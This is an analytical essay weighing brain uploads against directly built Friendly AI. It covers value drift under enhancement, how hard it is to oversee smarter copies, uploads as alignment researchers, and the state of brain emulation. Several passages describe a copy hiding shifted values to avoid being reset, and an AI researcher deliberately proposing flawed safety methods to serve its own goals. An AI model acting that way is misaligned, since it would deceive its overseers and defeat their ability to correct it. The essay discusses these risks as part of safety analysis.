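How much theory we need before enhancing an upload depends largely on how confident we have to be that it's safe. Doctors prescribe drugs they understand poorly, because trials show that the benefits are usually worth the risk. A team could likewise enhance many copies, watch them for years of subjective time and gain moderate confidence that the change was harmless. The defender of uploads complained that the objections gave no idea how likely things were to go wrong. The commenter denied that only "provable" friendliness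 would do, and said that the aim was to understand in any detail what was going on. This leaves room for an experimental science of how enhancement affects motives, which would be much less than a formal theory but might be enough for the early steps. It's hard to see how it could be enough for the later ones, when the minds would be unlike any that researchers had studied before.

### Would the changed mind want its old values back?

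The commenter's answer relies on the idea that values aren't stable. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, but values are like a marble on a flat table, which stays wherever the last nudge left it. If we replace ourselves with minds whose preferences are slightly different, those minds have no reason to return to our preferences, because they judge by their own. The next change won't undo the last one either, since the two are unrelated. The drift ends only when some mind in the series learns to keep its preferences fixed, and the best we can hope for is that this happens early.

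The defender replied that people's values have changed over the centuries and over their own lives, and that hardly anyone thinks this is bad. A reader of the 2009 essay similarly said that our goals change all the time and that we are usually happy about it, because our goals have improved by the standards of the new ones.

That last remark shows why the reply is weak. As a commenter in another discussion noted, someone who wandered entirely at random could also look back and see a path leading steadily to where they are now. Our approval of our current values is therefore poor evidence that they're better than our old ones. Another reader gave the extreme case of a man who deletes his own intelligence. He wouldn't regret it afterwards, but he has good reason not to do it.

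Still, some changes look good both beforehand and afterwards. A young man who despises foreigners may also believe that he should treat people as they deserve. When he gets to know some foreigners, he loses his contempt because it conflicts with that belief. His earlier self might have welcomed this correction if he had understood it. The defender hoped that enhancement would work like this. The preferences that people express now are almost certainly not their exact preferences, so cleverer and better-informed uploads might keep the same exact preferences and express them more accurately. They could make their best guess at their exact preferences, change themselves slightly to match and guess again. A large and varied population could help by correcting members who went badly wrong.

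This is a good account of what successful enhancement would be like. But the participant who posed the dilemma pointed out that the first guess may be awful, because people have little insight into their own preferences, and that raising an upload's intelligence might cause subtle psychological changes before the guessing starts. The procedure brings people closer to their exact preferences only if the faculty they judge with survives each step. The young man gives up his contempt because of his sense of fairness. If an enhancement weakened that sense, he would have nothing left to correct the error with.

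However, each version would have a reason to resist the next change, since further drift would usually be a loss by its own standards. The uploads could also keep a copy from before the first enhancement and give it a say in what happens. That would tend to correct drift instead of letting it build up, provided that the altered uploads still respected the copy's judgement or that somebody else could enforce it.

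### How quickly small errors add up

The following calculation is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from brain measurements. It treats a person's values as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, one for each thing the person might care about. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the values are. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

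Suppose that each enhancement turns the arrow by 5 degrees in a random direction. After one step its cosine with the original is cos 5°, which is about 0.996. At the next step, the sideways part of the turn is as likely to point back towards the original as away from it, so it cancels out on average and leaves another factor of cos 5°. After n steps,

expected cosine = (cos 5°)ⁿ

This is about 0.68 after 100 steps and 0.15 after 500. No single step looks alarming, but after 500 the upload's values bear little resemblance to the person's.

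Now suppose that the team keeps the original as a judge, and that it manages to remove 20% of the accumulated error before each new step. In a space with so many dimensions, a new random turn is almost always at right angles to the error that is already there, so the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. If e is the error in degrees just after an enhancement, it stops growing when

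e² = (0.8e)² + 5²

which gives about 8.3 degrees, however many steps follow. The judge doesn't need to be very good. If it removed only 2% of the error each time, the error would still level off at about 25 degrees.

Errors that all point the same way are more dangerous. If every enhancement turned the upload's values 5 degrees toward valuing power, they would be at right angles to the original's after 18 steps. With the 20% correction, the error would level off at 25 degrees, but with the 2% correction it would pass 90 degrees before levelling off. Consistent errors are quite likely if the team keeps whichever copies perform best, because it would also be selecting any motive that happens to go with good performance.

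How bad a given error would be depends on the fourth premise, that small losses matter a great deal. Imagine a superintelligent upload that moves the world as far as it can along its own arrow. If the original simply cares how far the world moves along the original's arrow, the cosine is also the share of the possible value that the original gets. An error of 8.3 degrees then loses about 1% of that value, which would be well worth accepting if the alternative was extinction. The defender thought of drift roughly this way, and was willing to accept a little of it to prevent a catastrophe.

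The commenter thought that preference contains a lot of detail and that losing even a small part of it would be highly undesirable. A good future may need many things, as a meal has to be both nourishing and free of poison. An error of only a few degrees could then ruin everything if it made a superintelligence stop caring about one of them. Nobody knows which picture is closer to the truth. One safeguard in human values, though, is that decent people care about what others want. An upload that had lost its own love of music but still cared about people could ask them whether they wanted music. The worst small errors would be those that damaged this concern for others, and the Parkinson's drugs and Williams syndrome suggest that particular motives can change while much else stays the same.

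### Could the original judge a much cleverer copy?

The calculation assumes that the original can recognise errors. This at first seems reasonable because the original knows its own mind better than any outsider does, and the altered copy is only slightly different. The team can also run several copies, question them separately, and pause or rewind them.

But the altered copy remembers being the original, so it has a good idea of what the original will ask and which answers will satisfy it. If the copy's values have shifted, it may want to avoid being restored from the backup, and the more intelligent it is, the better its chances of hiding the shift. Or it might sincerely believe that it has outgrown a moral mistake and offer an argument that the original can't fault, and sometimes that argument would be right. If the original rejected every change it didn't understand, it would also reject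 real moral progress, but if it accepted every argument it couldn't answer, it would provide hardly any check on the copy.

Small blind spots would also add up. Suppose that 2 degrees of each turn affect motives that the original never brings out. That part accumulates unchecked, and after 500 steps it alone would lower the expected cosine to 0.74, an angle of more than 40 degrees.

The team could instead let each version judge the next, so that the judge is never much less intelligent than the mind it examines. But each judge would then compare its successor with itself, and nobody would correct any drift away from the original person. A panel with members from every stage would keep some connection to the original, but its earlier members would increasingly have to trust the later ones. They could still check results they understood, as an amateur can see who won a chess game without following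 the moves, but that wouldn't help with a plan whose results would appear only once it was too late to stop it.

People who build AI also face the problem of judging minds more capable than their own. A reliable way to do this might make both projects safer without anyone defining exact preference, so they may lack the same thing even if the 2010 commenter was wrong about what it is. The original could probably judge the first few steps well, and one writer on LessWrong suggested stopping there. Under this proposal, the team would make minds slightly smarter than humans, with values not too different from ours, and those minds would stop enhancing and work on Friendly AI instead.

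## The reply that the hard part can be postponed

Making minds slightly smarter than humans and then stopping still requires somebody to get the first few enhancements right. Many defenders of uploads would rather not enhance anyone yet. An unenhanced upload already has human values and can do research, so its makers could run it fast and ask it to work out the missing theory.

The most important part of the separability claim is that the hard part can be postponed. Copying a person avoids having to write down human values, and ordinary precautions, such as choosing a decent person, can replace some of the theory. The remaining problem is keeping values intact while making a mind much more capable, which arises only when somebody starts enhancing the upload. A defender can therefore accept every premise of the 2010 argument and still deny that anyone has to solve this problem now.

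### Five dangers and their remedies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, gave a compact version of this reply in the 2013 thread. Another commenter had said that an upload's intelligence explosion was about as likely to turn out friendly "at random" as an AI's. Dai asked why anyone would talk about chance when the question was which technology to pursue. He then listed the dangers of uploads, with a remedy for each:

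- The person may have bad values, so choose the person carefully.
- The copy may be inaccurate, so test it thoroughly before running it at human speed or faster.
- Its values may change as it lives through more subjective time, so reset it periodically.
- Competition among uploads may change their values, so take over the world and form a singleton.
- Uploads may change their own values by modifying themselves. Once there is a singleton, it should study self-modification, Friendly AI and other dangerous technologies thoroughly before trying any of them.

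Dai thought these dangers were limited and foreseeable. A Friendly AI project, by contrast, could fail because its designers got one of many philosophical problems wrong or made an assumption whose danger nobody noticed.

Choosing a person to upload takes good judgement of character, which people already rely on, with mixed results, when they appoint judges and elect presidents. Testing the copy means comparing it with what friends and colleagues know of the original. Such tests may miss some errors in the copy's motives, but neither the choice nor the testing requires anyone to define exact preference.

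The periodic reset is the cleverest of the remedies, because restoring a saved file brings back the person's values exactly as they were, even if nobody can say what those values are. But it erases everything the upload has learned since the file was saved. If a team resets a researcher every five subjective years, and the restored copy needs a year to read its predecessor's notes, it has four years left for new work. As the notes pile up, reading them takes longer, and if it took four years, only one would be left for new work.

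Resetting also works better against slow changes than sudden ones. Suppose an upload has a 0.5% chance of changing abruptly in each subjective year, perhaps through a breakdown or a decision to seize power. The chance that this happens at least once in 100 subjective years is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, with or without resets. Resetting does limit how long the changed upload can act. At 50 times human speed, a limit of five subjective years is about five weeks of calendar time, which might or might not be short enough.

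Competition is dangerous because it rewards whatever sells. Salamon referred her audience to an essay by Bostrom about a world where people can engineer job skills separately from the traits that normally come with them. An employer might want an accountant's skill with figures without the accountant's love of music, and a copy that spent its evenings at the piano would lose work to one that didn't. A singleton could forbid this without a theory of preference, but creating one would mean taking over the world, which many people would fear more than the competition.

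Postponing the hard part may also be impossible. Someone replied to Dai that uploading would need large-scale technological development, and that many institutions would probably buy the same equipment, as they did for genome sequencing. Several groups would then have uploads at about the same time, and the first to enhance themselves would be those who had worked hardest at being first rather than at safety. Dai agreed that the technology wouldn't necessarily stay in one place, but he thought a major government might see the value of a large lead and set up something like the Manhattan Project. He found this more plausible than what would have to happen for Friendly AI to succeed.

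The advice on self-modification, unlike the rest, leaves the problem unsolved. The singleton would still need a theory of preference, or a very good substitute, before it made anyone superintelligent. So Dai's list describes a way to postpone the difficult part until there might be less of a hurry, but it doesn't refute the equivalence claim for superintelligent uploads. Whether postponing it helps depends on how long the other precautions hold and whether the uploads would use the time well.

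### Uploads as safety researchers

The idea that uploads should do the research for Friendly AI came up early. In one LessWrong thread, someone proposed uploading good people and letting them enhance themselves. Another reader replied that it seemed obviously better for these people to first work out what friendliness requires and then build it into a simple seed AI. The proposer was happy to leave that choice to the uploads.

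Salamon developed the idea in her talk with Shulman. She argued that fast uploads could give a careful project a long subjective lead in an arms race, and that people could prepare for uploads in advance. Uploads would be more or less human, so we already know roughly what could go wrong with them, whereas it's difficult to design safeguards for an AI that nobody has invented.

A team could also start the same person repeatedly from the same saved state, watch how they behave in a particular job, and give them the job only if they were reliable. Salamon illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can see every inmate. She called that picture dystopian and accepted that moral objections might prevent anyone from treating uploads this way. Even without such a system, she thought uploads might make better decisions than we do. They could live indefinitely, which might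 make them more careful about the distant future, and they might take warnings about the next radical change in technology more seriously because they had already seen one. This part of the argument is speculative, since many people have lived through radical changes without becoming cautious.

Her most interesting argument starts from Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Something like this could happen because faster computers let people use brute force to get results that once required insight. But uploads also run on computers. If computers become twice as fast, uploads think twice as fast, and an AI program they are testing seems to them to run at the same speed as before. Faster hardware would therefore be less likely to lead them to create a dangerous AI by accident, and they would have more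 time to watch what each program was doing.

Dai defended a similar plan in a separate exchange. He argued that humans can make at least some philosophical progress, but that nobody can build an AI from scratch that does the same without first understanding what philosophical reasoning is and why it works. A team of humans that has left something out of its idea of a good future may eventually notice the omission, while a newly designed AI might not.

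His opponent replied that we have no complete statement of the problem either, and that uploads would be in the same position as us. Dai answered that the uploads would be under much less time pressure. He said a singleton made of uploads could keep its values stable more easily, and nobody else could build a dangerous AI while it worked. The opponent instead expected a race between uploads working on Friendly AI and uploads working on any AI they could get to run. Dai explained that he was assuming an organisation that already had a singleton. The opponent said this was unlikely, and that anybody who counted on it had already given up a large portion of the future.

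The main disagreement was about whether anyone could give the uploads enough time. The opponent even wanted someone to plan how to get a prepared team of uploads working on Friendly AI before another kind of singleton could stop them. Dai's argument about philosophical progress is less persuasive than it was, because language models have learned a lot about philosophical reasoning from human writing without anyone having a theory of it. It's still unclear how far they can be trusted to improve on what they learned.

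The plan doesn't require uploads to finish moral philosophy. In a more recent discussion, the proposer of a related scheme thought it would be enough if some uploads could work out their own values, or how to build an AI that could, since they would have plenty of time once the danger of extinction had passed. The proposer wasn't very worried about losing 10 or 20% of what the future could contain. A critic feared that people might use the resources of whole galaxies to act on mistaken values, and preferred to pause AI for decades. Anyone who agrees with the critic needs the uploads to be right about much more than how to avoid extinction.

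### How much thinking time the plan provides

Suppose a team runs 100 copies of a researcher at 50 times human speed for two calendar years. The total is

100 × 50 × 2 = 10,000 researcher-years,

but the longest that any of them can spend following a single line of thought is

50 × 2 = 100 years.

A hundred copies can do a hundred separate calculations at once, but if each calculation depends on the result of the one before, 99 of the copies have to wait. Doubling the number of copies doubles how many separate calculations they can do in a given time but doesn't speed up a dependent sequence, whereas doubling the copies' speed doubles the rate of both.

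Speed may be harder to get. The 2026 memo on emulation calculated that roughly present-day chips might run an upload at five times human speed but not at ten. At five times, the same team would get 1,000 researcher-years but only ten consecutive years, which is too few if the problem needs a century.

Uploads might not be a cheap source of researchers either. One commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* estimated that a single upload would need 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4, or about $30 billion worth of the chips then in use. The commenter thought that even with much better chips, an upload would compare badly with putting ten or a hundred people in an office. The memo's estimate is far lower, at 20,000 chips per upload, but if each chip cost $30,000, 100 uploads would still cost $60 billion. The same money could pay 60,000 ordinary researchers half a million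 dollars a year each for two years.

But there aren't 60,000 people who are good at this work, and hiring more people doesn't add consecutive years of work. Uploads offer many copies of an exceptional person, each able to do more than a year of consecutive work in a calendar year.

Waiting for experiments would use up much of this time. To an upload running at 50 times human speed, a 30-day training run would seem to take 1,500 days, or just over four years. The team could start many runs at once, but it could do only about 24 one after another in two calendar years. Fast uploads would therefore be best at mathematics, philosophy and the careful study of results they already had. That suits work on the formal theory of preference that people wanted in 2010, but it's less suited to learning how trained AIs behave, which seems to require a lot of trial and error. The slow computers that Salamon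 liked for safety would also slow this research down.

A hundred copies of one person would also share that person's blind spots. Suppose a researcher never notices a fifth of the errors in a proof, and each copy has an even chance of noticing any of the others. Ten copies would together catch nearly all the errors they could notice but still miss about 20% of the total, and a hundred would do no better. If half of the hundred were copies of a second person with equally large but unrelated blind spots, they would miss about 4%. With five such people, they would miss about 0.03%.

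Real people's blind spots overlap, and all humans may share some, so the benefit would be smaller than this. Still, 20 copies each of five people would probably be much better than 100 copies of one. The team would then have to find five people it trusted.

### Uploads that can't learn

All this assumes that uploads can learn. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, proposed the plan discussed in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* In a comment there, he said that an upload made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He had earlier compared such an upload to H.M., a patient famous for being unable to form new memories. When a person learns, the connections between neurons change. A scan might show how strong these connections are at one moment but not the rules by which they change.

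Participants disagreed about how much this mattered. The organiser suggested uploading an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist just before the exam, and guessed the upload would do about as well as the student. A sceptic replied that the student had done most of the difficult learning in the months before. A copy of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't learn would know far more string theory than GPT-4, but it couldn't write groundbreaking papers, because it couldn't build new knowledge on top of new knowledge.

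The sceptic's position has become stronger since 2023. GPT-4 couldn't solve Olympiad problems, but in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their language models had reached gold-medal standard. Passing the exam would no longer set an upload apart from language models, though people might still trust the upload more.

Such uploads might help if Factored Cognition is true. This is the hypothesis that people can divide a hard problem into small pieces so that workers who each see only one piece can solve it together. Dalrymple was very unsure whether it's true. He didn't think uploading would save the world even if it were, or even if somebody managed to simulate learning, which was partly why he had stopped pursuing uploading.

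The plan faces a difficulty because the ability to be changed by experience makes an upload useful as a researcher but also makes its values less secure. If an upload forgot everything within minutes, its values would hardly drift and its makers would barely need to reset it, but it couldn't think for a century.

### A century spent on the wrong answer

One participant in the same discussion thought a community of unenhanced researchers with a hundred years could probably solve alignment, if it has a solution. Another guessed the researchers would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end of the hundred years.

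This objection is more serious than saying that the researchers would fail, because a team that knew it had failed could keep working. The objector expected the team to wrongly believe it had succeeded, and nobody can fully test a method for making a superintelligence safe until a superintelligence exists.

More time doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of accepting a false solution. Suppose that each year the researchers have a 1% chance of finding and accepting a real solution, and a 2% chance of accepting a false one. After ten years they will probably still be looking. After a hundred, there is about a 32% chance that they have accepted a real solution and a 63% chance that they have accepted a false one. The false one is twice as likely however long they wait. If better checking cut the yearly chance of accepting a false solution to 0.2%, then after a century they would have about a 58%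 chance of having accepted a real solution, a 12% chance of having accepted a false one, and a 30% chance of still searching. On these invented numbers, getting better at recognising false solutions helps more than decades of extra searching.

Even in mathematics, the field with the strictest standards of proof, experts can accept a plausible but wrong solution for a decade. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. But more time did expose the error, and the world's safety didn't depend on the proof in the meantime.

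Another participant asked the objector whether the guess applied only to today's typical researchers, or also to the most careful tenth of them, or to many copies of Yudkowsky. Someone else asked whether somebody would definitely build AGI at the end of the hundred years, using the best-looking proposal available. Uploads with only a two-year lead over a rival might have to use the best idea they had. A secure singleton could wait, and it could require several independent groups to try and fail to break a proposal before anyone used it. That would make a false solution less likely, but it wouldn't help with a mistake that every group made.

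Alignment may also be easier to make progress on than the objection suggests. One forum writer contrasted it with the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about what happens when you repeatedly take a number and halve it if it's even, or triple it and add one if it's odd. Nobody can find a pattern in the resulting sequences, but the writer thought alignment has enough structure for people to stumble on parts of a solution. Even so, people can find parts of a solution without knowing when it is complete.

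In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains the simple ideas that work reliably in practice. He thought that we could then probably build an aligned superintelligence. That textbook would be based on knowledge of which ideas had worked. A hundred years of thought inside a computer, with few experiments, might produce an equally long book without that knowledge.

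He later wrote that he no longer believed our civilisation would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, and that it would need to increase human intelligence first. According to a footnote in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Soares both think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They would rather people enhanced human minds, for instance through uploading, and left the problem to the smarter people who result.

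This reverses Dai's order, in which uploads would find the theory first and enhance themselves afterwards. If unenhanced minds can't find the theory, postponing enhancement achieves nothing, and somebody has to enhance people without it, which is unsafe according to the 2010 argument. One critic of Yudkowsky's position argued similarly that if we can't trust a complex system that nobody can analyse piece by piece, we shouldn't be comfortable with people who have an IQ above 300 either.

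Postponing the hard part may work if modest enhancements are safe without the theory and also enough to help people find it. The 2010 argument is weakest for small changes, and people a little smarter than today's best researchers might be much better at spotting a false solution. But nobody has shown that enhancements small enough to be safe would be enough to solve the problem.

Even a correct answer might not be used. A sceptic in the davidad discussion pointed out that we already know a completely effective strategy, not building strong AGI, but that there's no prospect of everyone following it. People might ignore the uploads' advice too. The best reply is that using a method for building safe AI is a smaller sacrifice than giving up AI, at least if the method doesn't take much extra time or money. People would still have to believe that it works. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of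 *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* worried about apparent progress on alignment that most people can't distinguish from real progress. If the uploads had found a real solution and a rival company was advertising a false one, governments might not know which to believe.

### AI systems in place of uploads

A developer that wants fast alignment researchers could try to build them as AI systems instead of copying a human. The organiser of the davidad discussion compared the plan with Superalignment, OpenAI's 2023 proposal to build an automated alignment scientist. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, but people still propose giving safety research to AI systems.

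In both plans, people create a moderately capable researcher that they can trust, then run many fast copies of it until they find out how to make a much more capable system safe. The plans differ in the reason for trusting the researcher. If training has given an AI that does this research goals its developers didn't intend, it might deliberately propose a flawed method that favours those goals. Its developers therefore need some solution to the alignment problem before they can rely on it to find a better one. An accurate copy of a decent person has no such motive at the start, and people have a lot of experience in deciding which humans to trust.

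This advantage doesn't extend to honest mistakes. A well-meaning upload or AI can mistake a plausible non-solution for a real one, and making either of them faster would make that happen sooner. AI systems might have a small advantage, because their blind spots probably differ somewhat from ours. A mixed team would catch errors that copies of humans would miss, although an AI trained on human writing has probably picked up some human mistakes too.

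The most obvious advantage of AI systems is that they already exist, so researchers can give one a problem today, see where it goes wrong and try again. Nobody can find out whether an upload would make a good researcher until somebody has made one. Developers can also use an AI that they don't fully trust for work that others can check, such as searching for a counterexample or writing a proof for a computer to verify. It's much riskier to rely on one to judge whether a whole approach is sound, which is where a trustworthy upload would be most useful. Uploads could also supervise AI systems much faster and more cheaply than biological humans can.

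The plans could be carried out one after the other. Salamon mentioned that a partially controlled AGI might help create uploads, which would then build a more sophisticated AGI. A commenter on the Institute's strategy update similarly suggested that if governments paused AI development, the last models built before the pause could speed up work on uploading. The commenter also noted that more capable models would help more, but that waiting for them would increase the risk of pausing too late.

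### How much better the later attempt has to be

Going through uploads means that several things have to go right before the research even starts to matter. Suppose there's a 0.9 chance that the copy is faithful, a 0.8 chance that the person stays trustworthy for as long as the research takes, and a 0.7 chance that somebody keeps rivals under control in the meantime. If each figure already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that all three go well is

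0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

These numbers are only illustrations. Let *d* be the chance of success if people try to build a Friendly AI directly, and let *s* be the chance that the uploads' solution works once they have had time to find it. Uploads are the better route if

0.504 × *s* > *d*,

which means that the later solution has to be about twice as likely to work as the direct attempt. If the direct attempt has a 10% chance, the uploads need 20%. If it has a 30% chance, they need 60%. And if the direct attempt has a better than even chance, no solution the uploads could find would make up for the risk of getting there.

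So the plan appeals most to people who think that researchers in a hurry will probably fail at alignment, but that the same researchers would probably succeed if they had long enough. An optimist about direct work has no reason to take on the extra risks. Someone who believes that unenhanced researchers would choose a false solution even after a century doesn't think *s* is much higher than *d*.

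The calculation overstates the risk from copying because it treats every failure as final. If the team always noticed an unfaithful copy and went back to working on AI directly, the uploads' solution would need to be only about 1.8 times as likely to work. But the calculation may understate the risk that the person becomes untrustworthy, because an upload project that can hold back all its rivals has a great deal of power. If that power lowered the chance of the person staying trustworthy from 0.8 to 0.6, the required ratio would rise to about 2.6.

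The calculation also assumes that uploads arrive before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. Suppose there's only a 20% chance of this, and that in the other 80% of cases people have to attempt Friendly AI directly after all. If work on uploads did no harm to that attempt, the required ratio would still be about two, because the cases in which uploads arrive too late would turn out the same either way. But suppose the work took talent away from AI safety, or helped others to build dangerous AI sooner, and so lowered the chance of direct success from 30% to 25%. The project would then be worthwhile only if

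0.2 × 0.504 × *s* + 0.8 × 0.25 > 0.3,

which requires *s* to be more than 0.99. The uploads would have to be almost certain to find a solution that works.

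## Making a faithful copy, and what that research releases

The 0.9 chance of a faithful copy in these calculations was an invented number. The real chance matters a great deal, because an upload starts with a person's values only if the copying preserves them.

In 2010 a critic of uploads argued that guaranteeing a faithful copy was a problem comparable to Friendliness. The critic thought technicians could very easily mistake a chemical response in neurons that contributes to thought for routine cell maintenance. If they left it out, every copy would differ from its original in the same way, perhaps obviously or perhaps subtly.

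Most copying errors would probably produce a copy that can't speak or think straight, which would be a terrible thing to do to someone but no threat to the world. A more dangerous copy would remember the original's childhood and reason just as well, but no longer mind hurting people. Many psychopaths have normal intelligence, so this combination is possible, and the makers can't count on other faults to reveal damaged motives.

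Still, the people checking a copy have an original to compare it with, which the designers of a Friendly AI lack. Whether fidelity is as hard as Friendliness depends on how much the checkers can learn from the comparison.

### How close a copy has to be

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, imagined telling a powerful AI to scan a human brain and run a copy that isn't crazy. The AI can't produce a perfect copy. The brain is almost certainly chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow until the copy and the original are thinking different thoughts. The instruction therefore has to say which differences are acceptable. He called a simulation S of an original process D "adequate" if using S costs almost nothing by our own standards:

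(expected value of using D) − (expected value of using S) < ε

where ε is some small amount.

This definition depends on what people value. One could describe the brain as a device for working out whether the number of synapse activations so far is odd or even, and every copy would get that wrong. Nobody cares about that error. But an AI couldn't learn from the physics that kindness matters and that whether the count is odd or even doesn't. If the AI had to know this before it could make a copy, uploading would need a good part of the theory that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

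Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this problem with a stricter standard that doesn't mention values. The AI would have to reproduce every neuron and synapse closely, and it would check its work on pieces no larger than two interacting cortical columns, small units of the brain's outer layer. This would rule out many harmless changes along with the harmful ones. The AI could also check its method without running millions of whole simulated brains for a few seconds each, which might amount to creating and killing millions of people.

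He saw a weakness in checking small pieces, which is that small errors may all point the same way. Suppose that each of 10,000 simulated synapses releases an amount of serotonin that is wrong by 1%. If the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about

1% / √10,000 = 0.01%.

If they are all too high, the total is 1% too high. An inspector who checks each synapse separately and accepts errors of up to 1% would pass both versions.

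A 1% excess of serotonin probably wouldn't turn anyone into a psychopath. Antidepressants alter serotonin signalling much more than that, and most people who take them remain recognisably themselves. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that brains generally tolerate small disturbances, and sees no reason to expect the same of an AI written from scratch. The inspector could measure totals as well as single synapses. But there are too many totals to measure them all, and the 2010 critic's worry was that nobody knows which ones matter.

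Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested another standard in a comment on Yudkowsky's page. One system tries to build a convincing copy, and an equally competent one tries to tell the copy from the real person by its behaviour. Nobody has to list the important differences in advance, provided the second system can learn to find them. Christiano thought a powerful judge could probably do this easily if a difference really mattered, but he expected Yudkowsky to consider it far too hard to rely on.

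### What tests would catch and what they would miss

A human team could do something similar by questioning the copy and comparing its answers with the person's. If the scan destroyed the brain, the team would need to collect the person's answers beforehand and ask her family for help afterwards. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the fair standard is how often the person agrees with herself. Suppose a woman questioned twice, a month apart, gives the same answer 80% of the time. A faithful copy should agree with her about as often. About 300 questions in each comparison would usually be enough to detect a copy that agreed only 70% of the time, but detecting one that agreed 79% of the time would take more than 25,000.

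That small difference could be harmless noise, or it could come entirely from the few questions about how to treat strangers. The team should therefore ask many questions about kindness, honesty and power, and not rely only on the average across all questions.

The copy doesn't have to match her exactly to be safe. Falling within the range of decent people might be enough, and Eth argues that psychology and psychiatry already offer ways to look for antisocial tendencies. This is an advantage over an unfamiliar AI, but psychiatrists have learned to recognise the disorders that illness and injury cause in living brains. A fault caused by a missing term in an equation might not resemble any of them.

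Tests like these would quickly catch a copy that was confused, depressed or openly cruel. Rare faults are harder to find. If a copy behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. At that rate, it could still get about 30 of 10,000 serious decisions badly wrong. A team with cheap computing could run a million trials instead, but the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials.

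Some faults would take years to appear. If the copy's synapses change with experience by slightly wrong rules, it might seem perfect for a month but become unrecognizable over ten years. To catch such faults early, the team could run one copy ahead of the others at five times human speed, so that it lives through ten years in two. But they would have nobody to compare it with, because the original wouldn't have lived those ten years yet, and people change a good deal in a decade anyway.

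A fault might also appear only when the copy has real power, or the copy might hide it. A deceptive copy is more likely to be caught than a deceptive enhanced upload, because an accidental fault doesn't make the copy smarter than the original person. But it could still fool that person's friends, as ordinary psychopaths fool theirs.

A copy could also match a person's behaviour but produce it in a different way. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would only be a simulation. The distinction matters because many different settings of neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity. A model that engineers have adjusted until it matches a brain's recordings may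 have the wrong settings, and could behave quite differently from the brain under conditions nobody recorded.

So fidelity is probably easier to achieve than Friendliness where the faults are obvious. For faults that are rare, hidden or slow to appear, the team faces much the same problem as people who test an AI, though it has the advantage of having started from a human brain.

### What researchers have copied so far

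The table shows how far the work had got by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped down to single synapses | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system, about ten times | Basic movements |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with corrections unfinished | Some eye movements and swimming against a current |
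| Fruit fly | About 166,000 in a male's central nervous system | The whole central nervous system | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | Some responses of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully corrected | Some brain-scan signals, using estimated wiring |

The most impressive result is a model of a fruit fly's brain that Philip Shiu, a co-author of the report, published with colleagues in 2024. It contains more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses, with the wiring taken from a real fly. The team had to adjust only one number, which scales the strength of all the synapses. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They used the model to predict which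 other neurons would respond, and what would happen if they silenced or activated particular ones. Experiments on flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions.

The model achieved this without much of a fly's chemistry. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, it omits direct electrical connections between cells, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation. In a living animal, chemicals like these help change its state, for instance from hungry to full. This is close to what the 2010 critic feared. A model can leave out chemistry that probably matters for motivation and still pass nine tests in ten, because the tests didn't measure motivation.

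Worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, yet they all show normal worm behavior. This supports Eth's view that nervous systems tolerate a lot of variation. But an upload has to reproduce one individual, and some of that variation may be what makes the individual distinct. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left. A good test of fidelity would be to observe such a fly, copy its brain and see whether the copy also prefers to turn left. For now, recordings and a wiring map from the same animal are extremely rare. One project has recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva for about two hours and is now mapping that fish's brain, so a similar test may soon be possible.

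In 2026 a company called Eon Systems claimed to have gone further, connecting a complete fly brain to a simulated body and producing several behaviours, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The brain was Shiu's 2024 model. The connection to the body was new, and the company had not released it. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes Shiu as a senior scientist at Eon and gives the model's accuracy as 95%, compared with 91% in the report.

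Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and current projects aim to map about 2 to 3% of one by volume.

In September, after the release of the male fly's wiring map, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the code he could find and wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), "We have not uploaded flies." Most of those demonstrations didn't cover the whole path from the senses to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration admitted that the fly had learned a single song and couldn't play others.

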